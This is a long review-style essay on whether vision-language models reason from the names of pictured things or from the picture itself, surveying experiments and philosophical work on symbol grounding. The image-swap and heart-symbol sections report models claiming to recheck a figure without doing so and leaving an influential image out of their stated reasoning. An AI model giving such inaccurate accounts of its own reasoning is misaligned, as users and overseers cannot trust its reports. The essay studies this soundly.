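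Levental proposes that the models behave as if they had an accurate route for text in images and a much vaguer one for everything else. Shrinking the image can't explain the gap, because the characters were shrunk too. Gridlines hardly helped, raising Claude's F1 on the squares only to 32.6%.

The result supports the naming hypothesis less than it seems. A # doesn't name anything, and to copy the grid correctly a model has to put 225 marks in the right order, which is information no caption would contain. So the image tokens can carry the positions of many small marks, at least when the marks are of a kind the model has learned to register from reading text. The gap could come from training on text in images and have little to do with names.

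The experiment was also small. Levental ran each condition once through the companies' websites, except for a second Gemini run, which went worse. Gemini placed the squares fairly well on the five sparsest grids, with an F1 of 68.0%, but filled the dense ones with repeated L-shapes. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better than its predecessor on questions about grids.

### Arrows in a food web

Diagrams are a better test of the hypothesis because the items in them have names, while the connections between those items can be arbitrary. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) generated diagrams in which random arrows joined two to nine items, and collected 1,001 real diagrams from science subjects. They asked nine models, mostly from 2024, multiple-choice questions with four options about these diagrams.

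In the random diagrams, GPT-4o correctly identified which item was present in 99.2% of cases and which pair was connected in 76.6%. The averages for all nine models were 87.5% and 58.9%. In the real diagrams, GPT-4o correctly answered 73.9% of the questions that asked only about the drawn connections and 84.1% of those that also required background knowledge, such as which animal is not a predator of krill. The second kind should be harder, unless the model already knows the food chain.

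Hou and colleagues then redrew the artificial diagrams so that the arrows joined things with related meanings. Average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 70.9% on questions about which pair was connected, but hardly changed (52.6% and 53.3%) on questions about how many things were connected to a given one.

They also made two altered versions of one food web, one with no arrows and one with random arrows. GPT-4o gave the same answers about predators and the number of food chains each time, as the hypothesis predicts when the names in the picture stay the same.

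The researchers conclude that the models' success with diagrams is an illusion created by background knowledge, which is too strong a claim for GPT-4o. Background knowledge doesn't help with random arrows, so GPT-4o's score of 76.6% with four options means that it read the connection in roughly two questions out of three and guessed the rest. Its score was only six points higher when the arrows connected related things. The conclusion fits the weaker models better, and the food web is a single example. A more modest reading is that these models read some of the arrows and rely on the language prior for the others.

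### Recalling a fact about a pictured thing

For some questions about a picture, it makes sense to name the thing shown and then use the name. A person shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in will identify the glacier and then remember that it is in Argentina. A model that worked this way should do as well as a text-only model given the name.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recall facts as well from a picture as from a name. They first asked each vision-language model what the picture showed, and dropped the question if the model was wrong. Then they asked the model for a fact about the pictured thing, and asked the language model it was built from the same question with the thing named in words. Eleven of the 14 vision-language models did worse than the language models they were built from. The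 table shows five of the 14, with their accuracy when they answered directly and when they reasoned step by step first.

| Model | Name in words | Picture | Name, step by step | Picture, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

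Venhoff and colleagues propose that some vision-language models recall facts less well from pictures because they identify the pictured thing too late. A text-only model retrieves facts about a thing in its early layers, at the tokens that spell its name. In the LLaVA models, a linear probe could barely identify what a picture showed from the early layers, and its accuracy rose sharply only in the middle ones, after the layers that would have retrieved the fact. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose recall dropped little or not at all with pictures, the probes succeeded from the early layers on.

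To check that this timing mattered, the researchers patched the text-only model's early-layer activity for the name into the LLaVA models. This recovered 35% of the difference in accuracy on questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly. Patching it in at random positions recovered 16%, so perhaps half of the effect depended on putting it in the right position.

Text-only models have a similar problem when a question takes two steps, such as naming the birthplace of a book's author. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes how models work out the first step in their lower layers and use the result in the upper ones, which may no longer contain the fact needed for the second step. Copying activity from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models still fail such questions even when they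 know both facts. The LLaVA models' trouble with pictures thus comes partly from an ordinary limit of networks that run their layers in a fixed order.

Step-by-step reasoning avoids this limit because the model writes out the name, which then goes through the early layers like any other word. It raised Pixtral-Large's score on pictures to within a point of its score on names. It did not help the smallest LLaVA, which scored 19% without it and 18% with it.

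On questions of fact, the hypothesis fits the models that do well. Gemma and Qwen used the same layers for a picture as for a name. The older models fell short because they did not turn the picture into something like the name early enough.

### Swapping the picture while the model reasons

Models that reason at length often write things like "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether the models actually look again when they write this. They prepared 800 pairs of nearly identical pictures for mathematics and exam questions, where the two pictures in each pair had different correct answers. The model reasoned about one picture until it reached an answer. The researchers then swapped in the other picture, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own reasoning, and let it continue.

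All 15 open models tested did much worse than when they saw the second picture alone. The table shows two sizes of Qwen3-VL, each in an ordinary version and a "Thinking" version trained to reason at length. The last column gives results when a user asked the model, in a new message, to look at the image again.

| Model | Second picture alone | After the swap | After the swap and a user's request |
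|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

This is the best evidence for the prediction that reasoning carries on unchanged when the picture changes. The Thinking models lost two to three times as many points as the ordinary ones, and accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning. The models' attention to the image tokens rose only a little after the sentence about checking, and about twice as much when a user asked them to check. When Shi and colleagues doubled the weight of the image tokens in the smaller Thinking model's attention, its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, so too little attention to the picture caused part of the failure.

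The models made some use of the new picture. The two pictures in a pair have different answers, so a model that ignored the second would be wrong nearly every time. The largest Thinking model was right about a third of the time.

The test is also artificial, since pictures don't normally change while somebody is thinking about them. People miss such changes too. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, about half of the pedestrians who were giving a stranger directions failed to notice when a different person took the stranger's place. But the pedestrians had not just said that they were checking. Users who read "let me check the figure again" in a model's reasoning will naturally trust the answer more, but the model's test results suggest that the phrase is a weak reason to do so.

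The same habit may explain some answers about single pictures. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 called unequal circles equal in altered illusions, and one of the five possible causes they list is a model's tendency to continue in the most expected way.

### A heart that changes a computer program

The evidence so far mostly shows models relying on words when they should rely on the picture. *A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, reports an effect in the other direction, where a picture changes what the model does but the words for it do not. The group gave models a simple programming problem, which was to list the items in a branching structure in order. A program can do this correctly either by recursion, where a function calls itself on each branch, or by iteration, with a loop.

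Without an image, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always chose iteration. When the researchers added a picture of a red heart and an instruction to look at it, both chose recursion in all 20 attempts. Across 288 symbols (24 shapes in 12 colours), triangles, hearts and circles pushed Claude towards recursion in nearly any colour. A branching arrow did not, although it looks a little like a recursive program.

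The researchers then replaced each picture with a caption, such as "an image of a yellow heart", repeated until it took up about as much space as the image. If the model only used the picture's name, the caption should have had the same effect. Across symbols, the correlation between the picture's effect and the caption's effect was −0.05 for Claude, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random noise and ordinary photographs didn't push any of the models towards recursion. Rotating a symbol or shuffling its pixels greatly weakened its effect, so the models were responding to a shape they recognised.

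The models also described this influence poorly. When asked directly whether a symbol meant recursion or iteration, they gave answers that correlated only weakly with what the symbol made them do. When the researchers included a symbol without mentioning it, GPT-5.4's share of recursive programs rose by up to 50 percentage points, and its reasoning never referred to the image.

The figures for Gemini's reasoning are less reliable. Tartaglini and colleagues report that it dismissed the symbol as irrelevant in 71.5% of the cases where the symbol had an effect, but they counted any change of at least 10 percentage points as an effect. Gemini chose recursion 40% of the time without an image, so with 20 attempts per symbol, about half of all symbols would show a change that large by chance even if none had any real effect. Some of Gemini's dismissals were therefore probably correct.

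The change from 0% to 100% in Claude and GPT-5.4 can't be luck, and it contradicts the prediction that a caption affects a model as the picture does. But the task didn't depend on the picture. The heart influenced the model without giving it anything to reason from, just as a pink shop might lead someone to buy more sweets without their reasoning from the colour. Some of the other associations come closer to using a picture's form. Horizontal lines pushed Gemini towards searching a branching structure level by level, and vertical lines towards following each branch to the bottom.

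### Matching shapes that have no names

Testing whether a model can reason about what it cannot name requires shapes without names. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) used squiggles, which are irregular closed curves. The model was given two pictures with the same four squiggles in different places. One squiggle in the first picture was marked, and the model had to pick the same one from the four in the second, labelled A to D. Another version of the test used ten outlines with ordinary names.

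Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time with squiggles and 63% with nameable shapes, where guessing gives 25%. So names help a good deal, as the hypothesis predicts. But if the model had simply named the marked shape and then looked for that name, as the hypothesis says, it should have scored about 82% rather than 63%, based on its accuracy when tested on each step separately.

The model's limited success with squiggles came from comparing the pictures directly. Zhang identified 32 attention heads, spread over 24 layers, that pass information from the first picture's image tokens to the second's. Blocking this transfer lowered accuracy on squiggles by 15.2 points, to about the level of guessing.

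Part of what those heads compute never reaches the answer. A probe on the model's activity at the answer position identified the correct letter for squiggles 64% of the time. After Zhang corrected the model's answers for any preference for particular letters, the probe was still more accurate than the model by 21 points on squiggles and 19 on nameable shapes. Editing the part of the activity that the probe reads changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model was basing its answers on something else.

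This disagrees with earlier work by Shahgir and colleagues, who argued that the gap between the information inside a model and its answers is widest for things without names, and who narrowed the gap by teaching the model arbitrary names. Zhang objects that their probe was given the locations of the shapes, which the model has to find for itself. Because the matching shapes are identical copies, a probe given their locations can match them almost perfectly from the vision encoder's output alone. The objection seems right, and it makes the gap a poor measure of how much names matter. It does not affect the 22-point difference in the model's own accuracy.

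The results were different for photographs. The model had to find the same part on two different objects of one kind, so the parts were not exact copies. The image tokens held information about the match, but little of it reached the answer. Zhang then trained only the heads that compare the two pictures, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, and accuracy rose by 25 to 28 points. That gain is hard to explain if the model mainly lacked words. All of these are open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show what larger ones do.

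### A playing card as 45,000 numbers

The hypothesis usually holds that the vision encoder recognises things and the language model reasons about them. A test from November 2026 suggests that strong models don't need this division of labour. In *What Did Astra See?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Eam and Skye (2026) took a picture of the jack of spades, 100 pixels wide and 150 high, and wrote the red, green and blue values of every pixel into a text file. They left out the image's dimensions. They asked GPT-6 Astra what the file was, and told it to use no tools except to read it.

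The model replied that its best guess was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It described a white background, a grey border, black corner markings and a coloured design repeated upside down in the lower half. To find that repetition in a plain list of 45,000 numbers, the model had to work out that a new row starts every 300 numbers. It might have guessed the width of 100 pixels by luck, so Eam and Skye tried a version 94 pixels wide, and the model named the card again.

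There were no image tokens, so the language model itself recognised the card. Willison described similar earlier research in October 2025. SVG files describe drawings as text, and when researchers strengthened a model's internal features for "owl" or "unicorn", it wrote files that drew smileys resembling those creatures.

Two trials with one card are too few to measure how often the model can do this. Its answer also expressed more confidence that the picture was a playing card than about the rank and suit, and someone who knew only that it was a court card with black corner markings would have a one in six chance of guessing the jack of spades. The card's design is on Wikipedia, so the training data may well have included it. Still, identifying a playing card from unlabelled numbers is impressive. It also blurs the hypothesis's distinction between naming and inferring, since a model that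 recognises a picture by working through text does both at once.

### Which answers run through words

Much of the evidence cited for the hypothesis that models reason from words can't settle it. Models fail at counting, tracing ropes and placing squares, which captions don't cover, but a model that reasoned directly from a blurred picture would fail at them too. Experiments can tell the two apart by changing the picture while keeping the names of the things in it the same, or by replacing the picture with those names.

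The results of those experiments depend on the task. Models answer mostly from words when the question is about a fact, when a diagram shows common knowledge, and when they are continuing a long chain of reasoning they have written. They do not rely on words this way when matching one shape with another. A heart can also change a program without the word "heart" being involved. The hypothesis is therefore false as a general account of vision-language models, but it is well supported as a description of what they often do, mainly for open models and GPT-4o.

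Results from self-description are also evidence against the general claim that models reason from words about the picture. A model that already did so should gain little from writing a description before answering, but a small Qwen model gained almost 29 points on questions about where an object was.

There is less evidence about the strongest models. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could identify mistakes in assembled IKEA furniture from a photograph about 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model in November 2025. A shelf with one bracket the wrong way round contains the same parts as a correct one, and most people would give the two the same caption. A model that can tell them apart is therefore using more of the picture than the names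 of the parts in it.

### Whether naming first is a defect

People also put what they see into words, and the words affect what they remember. In 1932 Leonard Carmichael and colleagues showed people simple ambiguous drawings, such as two circles joined by a line, and called the same drawing "eyeglasses" for some and "dumbbell" for others. When people later redrew it, their drawings tended to look more like the object they had heard named.

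Words can help people compare things as well. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Jonathan Winawer and colleagues reported in 2007 that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the colours had different names. The advantage disappeared when they had to rehearse a string of digits at the same time, which suggests they were using the words.

Naming a thing also lets a person use what they know about it. For Brandom, understanding the word "suitcase" includes inferring that the thing is probably heavy. A model that identifies a glacier and then recalls its country is doing what a geographer does. The LLaVA models would have been better if they had done this sooner.

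Reasoning from a name causes mistakes when the name leaves out what the question depends on. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found in 1990 that people who described a robber's face after watching a video were worse at picking him out than people who had not described it. The word "suitcases" describes the luggage in the garage well enough for almost any question except whether it will fit. To answer that, someone standing in the garage would look again at the size of the suitcases.

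A vision-language model could also look back at the picture while it writes, since the image tokens stay in the sequence. The swap experiment shows that it often doesn't, even when it writes that it will, and that one message from a user usually makes it do so. Shi and colleagues suggest training models on examples in which the picture contradicts their earlier reasoning, so that they learn to notice such contradictions without being told.

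## Whether a model's words can be about what is in the picture

Suppose a model passes every test described so far. It looks back at the suitcases in the garage, judges their size correctly and answers that they won't fit. Some philosophers would still deny that its word "suitcase" is about suitcases. They argue that a person's word stands for a kind of thing in the world, while the model's word is a list of numbers computed from other lists. The best-known argument of this kind is four decades older than these models and already includes a reply to the suggestion that adding a camera would give the words meaning.

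### The man in the room gets a camera

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, based only on the characters' shapes. He doesn't know that he is receiving stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. A computer running the program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

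The Robot Reply, which Searle attributes to people at Yale, holds that the Chinese room lacks understanding because it has no contact with the world, and that a computer inside a robot with a television camera and working arms would understand. A vision-language model given a photograph has something like the robot's camera but not its arms.

Searle first responds that the robot reply gives up the claim he was attacking, that running a program is enough for understanding, because it also requires causal relations with the outside world. He then repeats the thought experiment with himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules and still understands only the rules. Since nothing else in the robot could understand, he concludes that the robot understands nothing and moves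 only because of its wiring and its program.

Critics dispute each step of the argument, including the premise that camera input is only more symbols. Müller reports Searle's view that any such input is "just more Chinese" to the man in the room, and this seems to fit vision-language models, which receive a patch of a photograph as 588 numbers. But a grid of brightness values preserves a banana's outline, whereas the word "banana" has nothing in common with the fruit. If Searle coloured in squares according to the numbers, he would see the banana. GPT-6 Astra did something comparable when it identified the jack of spades from 45,000 unlabelled numbers. Searle could answer that he would be looking at the drawing with his own eyes, while the computer has nobody inside to look. So the objection shows that pixel values are not arbitrary signs, but not that processing them by rule produces understanding.

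Another premise is that the man could follow the rules without ever learning what the symbols stand for. Most people agree at once, but they may be picturing a much smaller job than the real one. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one per second, the man would need over 400 years per token, and about a quarter of a million years for the 576 image tokens of one LLaVA photograph. This doesn't refute Searle, but it is a reason to distrust quick intuitions about whether such a process could involve understanding. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) makes a different objection, that Searle grants the computer too much. The man already understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it. A processor starts with none of that, so the paper concludes that its position is worse than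 his.

Critics most often attack the step from the man to the whole system. They say that he is only one part, and that the room as a whole might understand. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system is inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. That doesn't quite follow, because a process inside a person can have properties that the person lacks, just as a liver makes bile without the person knowing how. Searle answers that if we credit a subsystem with understanding because it processes information, we must credit stomachs with it as well. Defenders can say that stomachs don't answer questions. Searle would say that the room was meant to show that good answers don't prove understanding, and the two sides tend not to get past this disagreement.

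The last premise is that rule-following can't produce meaning even when the symbols have the right causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents the Robot Reply as the view that a symbol gets its meaning from the agent's causal relations to the things it applies to. If that view is right, it doesn't matter that the man has never heard of the camera, just as a sealed letter is about something even if the courier has no idea what it says. Searle tests for meaning by asking what the man knows, but his opponents think meaning depends partly on things outside him.

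Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says that we are machines, and that an artificial one might understand if it had the causal powers of a brain. He doesn't say what those powers are, except that a copy of the brain's pattern of activity would lack them, even if someone built it out of water pipes and valves. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) replies that neural networks now imitate the brain's structure, but for this reason that would not have persuaded him.

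### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's argument into a question about symbols in general, known as the symbol grounding problem. A program handles its symbols by their shapes, so what connects them with anything except other symbols? *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) repeats the usual comparison to someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more characters.

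Harnad proposed starting from the senses. A system would need "iconic" representations, which preserve the shape of what falls on its sensors, and "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. It could then name the categories and use those names to define other words. In his example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by being told it is a horse with stripes.

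A vision-language model seems to fit Harnad's plan closely. The vision encoder turns pixels into features that distinguish dogs from beaches, training on captions links those features to names, and the language model supplies the definitions. Harnad also expected neural networks to do the sensory part. If the grounding problem was that a program has only words, giving it pictures seems to solve it.

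### Five kinds of grounding and two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask Harnad's question about models that compute with vectors, the lists of numbers described earlier, and first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. For the word "banana", sensorimotor grounding ties the word to stored images and movements, such as the look of the fruit and the action of peeling it. Relational grounding ties it to other words, such as "fruit". In communicative grounding, two speakers make sure that they mean the same thing by it. Epistemic grounding ties it to entries in a store of facts, and referential grounding ties it to actual bananas.

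They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Harnad's proposal links a word to an image inside the system, but it doesn't explain what makes that image about bananas.

On this account, referential grounding requires two things. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal link, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use the state for that information. This isn't enough, because every effect carries information about its cause and most effects don't mean anything. It also doesn't allow for mistakes, since smoke from a smoke machine isn't wrong about a fire.

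So they also require a history that gave the state the function of carrying the information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood kept their owners alive, which is why hearts still exist. In the same way, cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so it is an error when one fires where there is no edge. Learning, like evolution, can confer functions.

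In their view, even a model trained only on text meets the first condition, because people who deal with the world wrote the text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our word for it refers to it. The second condition is harder to meet, since the immediate task in training is to predict the next token. Their main argument concerns the later stage, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human judges prefer. When judges prefer true answers, training keeps the internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

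They argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. It developed internal states that tracked which player held each square, and when the researchers flipped a piece in those states, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

On this account, meaning depends on a model's training history, so a model whose parameters reached the same values by chance would mean nothing by its words. Some critics find it odd that a short final stage of training could determine whether a model's words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are explaining reference, not ability, and that simple creatures can have states that refer to things while impressive systems lack them. They also say that having such states does not amount to understanding.

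### Why they think pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, images aren't necessary for reference. They aren't sufficient either, because image input alone doesn't give a model the right history. CLIP, for example, was trained only to match images with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of representing the world. They say that a model like LLaVA inherits whatever reference its language model already had, and that connecting it to a vision encoder adds none.

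This seems wrong about LLaVA. They describe such models as keeping the language model frozen, but Liu and colleagues froze LLaVA's language model only at first and then trained it on questions about pictures. If selection for accurate answers about the world confers a function, selection for accurate answers about pictures ought to confer one too. But LLaVA's training answers came from text-only models, so the training rewarded agreement with text about the pictures. The Kimi Team's later method is a better example, since it rewards correct results on tasks that a model can't solve without the image.

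*The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in a journal in February 2026. In a Brains Blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière keep its conclusion about images but point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links images to actions that succeed or fail. They write that at least some internal states in these systems survive training because they help the system bring about a particular result in the world. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also tune a PID controller, a simple device of the kind that holds an oven at a set temperature, until its states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller's states refer in a very thin sense, as they already accept for cells that detect edges. But anyone who finds that absurd will think their two conditions are too weak.

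### Borrowed meaning

Harnad answered them in June 2023 in *Vector Grounding?*, a post on his blog Skywritings, though he admits he had only skimmed the paper. He agrees that most words need no direct contact with their objects. In his group's work on dictionaries, about 1,000 words were enough to define all the rest. But a speaker has to ground those 1,000 directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things they name. Blind people can learn about colour from what others tell them because their own experience has grounded enough of the other words. A text-only model has no directly grounded words, so Harnad thinks its words have meaning only for us.

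The uranium example therefore isn't a problem for Harnad. The disagreement is about whether the base can belong to other people. A vision-language model is an awkward case for him, since it can recognise apples but can't pick one up. He writes that an autonomous robot that learned to do both "would have a shot at it", and that it is unclear how many senses or what kind of body the robot would need.

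Others say that a model's words borrow their meaning from people. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, starts from the frog, a favourite example in theories that explain meaning by function. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the world that the detector represents is also the world that selects it. Human judges select a language model instead, by rewarding text that satisfies them. The judges live in the world that the text describes, but only their reward reaches the model. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their words "outside" and "heavy" soon change meaning. Outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step out for some fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

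The argument is strong against text-only models but weaker against models that process images. Cojocariu says that the frog's detector is coupled to the fly because removing the fly stops the firing, and that a language model has no such coupling. A vision-language model does have one, at least while it processes an image. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that a model's activity differed measurably between a blue banana and a yellow one. The settlers' model could also correct its description of the weather from a photograph of the surface of Mars, if it used the photograph.

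Cojocariu has another reason to reject cameras as a source of grounding. On this view, grounding develops through a sequence of encounters, each from a particular place, in a creature that cares how they turn out. Training on large batches of data in parallel has none of these features. The point about caring is somewhat persuasive, since a child who has been burnt has a reason to care what "hot" means. It is less clear why the order of training should matter. Cojocariu also concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language, so nothing a model wrote could count against the theory.

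Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that the models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person in situation h can consult reliable texts and draw a set of conclusions, P_human(h). A user can also put the question to a model and read its output as a set of claims, P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound when

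P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when every claim in it is one that the person could have drawn. Any other claim is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. People also have experience of the world, which the model's route lacks. Whatever its output seems to mean, they conclude, comes from content that people had already grounded.

Their diagram covers text, and an image doesn't fit neatly into it. Light from a garage produces a photograph of it without anyone having to describe the garage, and the photographer may not even have noticed the suitcases. So a model that works out from the photograph that the luggage won't fit is not taking that conclusion from anyone, though it may have learned the word "luggage" from people.

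### A room full of sarcastic pictures

*Are MLMs Trapped in the Visual Room?* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adapts Searle's argument to pictures. In the Visual Room, an operator who understands nothing about images follows manuals for recording shapes, objects and facial expressions, then combines the records into a description or a verdict such as "this is sarcasm". Zhang, Zou and colleagues say that such a system might describe every detail and still miss the intention behind the picture. *Visual Room 2.0* (2025) restates the thought experiment.

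To measure the gap, the researchers collected 924 images with captions from Reddit, about half of them sarcastic according to the people who posted them. A model first described each image. If its description was close enough to one written by a person, the researchers counted the image as perceived and checked whether the model also judged the sarcasm correctly. Averaged over six models and two ways of prompting, 17.1% of these judgements were wrong. With plain prompting, GPT-4V, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were wrong on 10.4% to 12.7%. The researchers report no human score, so it is hard to say how bad these error rates are.

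The images may also have mattered less than the design suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 85.4% on the whole set and 80.1% with the image removed, Gemini 82.0% and 79.3%, and GPT-4V 85.6% and 76.6%. It is unclear from the paper whether the models kept the human-written description when the image was removed. If they didn't, the caption alone was nearly enough, and Claude's mirage score on this test is 0.94. If they did, that description could largely replace the picture. The sarcastic posts came from forums about sarcasm, irony and satire, and the others from forums such as "cute" and "love", so a model could do fairly well by recognising the type of post.

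The better evidence comes from a handful of altered examples. One post showed a laptop that had crashed to a blue screen, with the caption "Best laptop ever!" When the researchers changed "Best" to "Worst", the post became a plain complaint, but GPT-4V and Claude 4 still called it sarcastic. They failed to follow a change in meaning, which would count against them under the second of the four standards for understanding.

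The test result does not support the Visual Room argument, however. Zhang and colleagues, like Searle, stipulate that the operator can give correct verdicts without understanding. On that assumption, no score, whether 83% or 100%, could reveal whether a model has the kind of understanding the thought experiment is about. The test is still useful for measuring whether models grasp what a poster meant.

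### What experiments on grounding have measured

Psychologists have evidence that people draw on something like perception when they read. After a sentence about hammering a nail into a wall, readers respond faster to a picture of a horizontal nail than a vertical one, though the sentence doesn't mention the nail's direction. In 2024 Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and Sean Trott adapted such experiments for models that match images with text, including CLIP. The models were sensitive to the colour and shape that a sentence implied, but not to size, orientation or loudness, and their scores did not fully account for people's responses. The models are old now, and the study compares how models and people connect words with perception. A system could refer to nails without making that connection the way people do.

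Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch to watch the connection form. They began with transcripts of adults talking to children, which include notes on what was happening in the room. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model had no hint that the book in the scene and the "book" in the conversation belonged together. The researchers then measured how much a matching scene helped to predict the spoken word:

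G = average of log [ P(word | matching scene) / P(word | other scene) ].

If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.02 when the scene contains a book and 0.01 when it contains a toy, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. The gain rose steadily in transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and how often the two tokens had appeared near each other explained less and less of it. An older kind of network, which compresses everything it has read into one running summary, showed almost no gain.

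The effect was weaker with photographs. For the mismatched condition, an image generator repainted the region containing the object. The researchers found about 13 attention heads that carried information from the object's patches to the position just before the word. Switching these heads off roughly halved the probability of the right word, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it by about a sixth. Even with the matching picture and all heads active, the models typically gave the right word a probability of about 1 in 2,200, assuming the logarithms are natural. The researchers found heads that behave similarly in the much larger LLaVA-1.5 but did not test the effect of switching them off.

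Wu and colleagues present this as grounding in Harnad's sense. Harnad would probably object that in the transcripts the "scene" is only a second set of words. The result with photographs is more interesting, but it shows only that the model has learned to use the scene as context for predicting the next word. It does not show whether that word refers to books.

### About bananas, or about this banana

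The word "grounding" covers two questions. One is whether the model's word "banana" is about bananas. The other is whether a description the model has just written is about the picture it was given.

Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, they may not be about a picture. In one mirage, GPT-5 described kidney tissue on a slide that the Stanford group never sent. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that GPT-5's word "kidney" refers to kidneys, it does so in this reply too, because the model's history is the same whether or not a slide arrives. A student could learn something true about kidneys from the answer, but it doesn't describe a slide, because there was none. In Floridi and colleagues' terms, a person in the same situation could conclude nothing about the tissue, so any verdict on it lies outside P_human(h), even one that happens to match the slide the question came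 from.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory can explain part of what went wrong. When a frog snaps at a pellet, a detector whose function is to indicate flies has misfired. If the hypothesis in *Mirage Probes* is correct, then in some mirages the wording of the question sets off internal activity like that for a real picture, which would be a similar misfire. So a model can have states whose function is to represent what is in an image and still produce them when there is no image.

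Cases in which the model does receive the image are less clear-cut. Someone who guesses that a face-down card is a heart has made a claim about that card, and may be right, but has not seen its suit. Similarly, a model shown a yellow banana may answer "yellow" from its language prior. The answer is about this banana because the user asked about it, but the colour comes from what the model learned about bananas in general.

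The connection to the particular thing can also exist without the general one. A supermarket scale with a camera prints "banana" when a customer puts bananas on it, and the label depends on that particular bunch. Few people would say that the word means anything to the scale, and "red" means little more to a parrot that says it on seeing a tomato.

Searle, Harnad and Cojocariu are arguing about the general connection between a model's words and things in the world, and a developer could eliminate every mirage without settling that argument. Nor would proving that a model's word "pneumonia" refers to pneumonia show that the model had received a particular patient's X-ray, since the upload could have failed.
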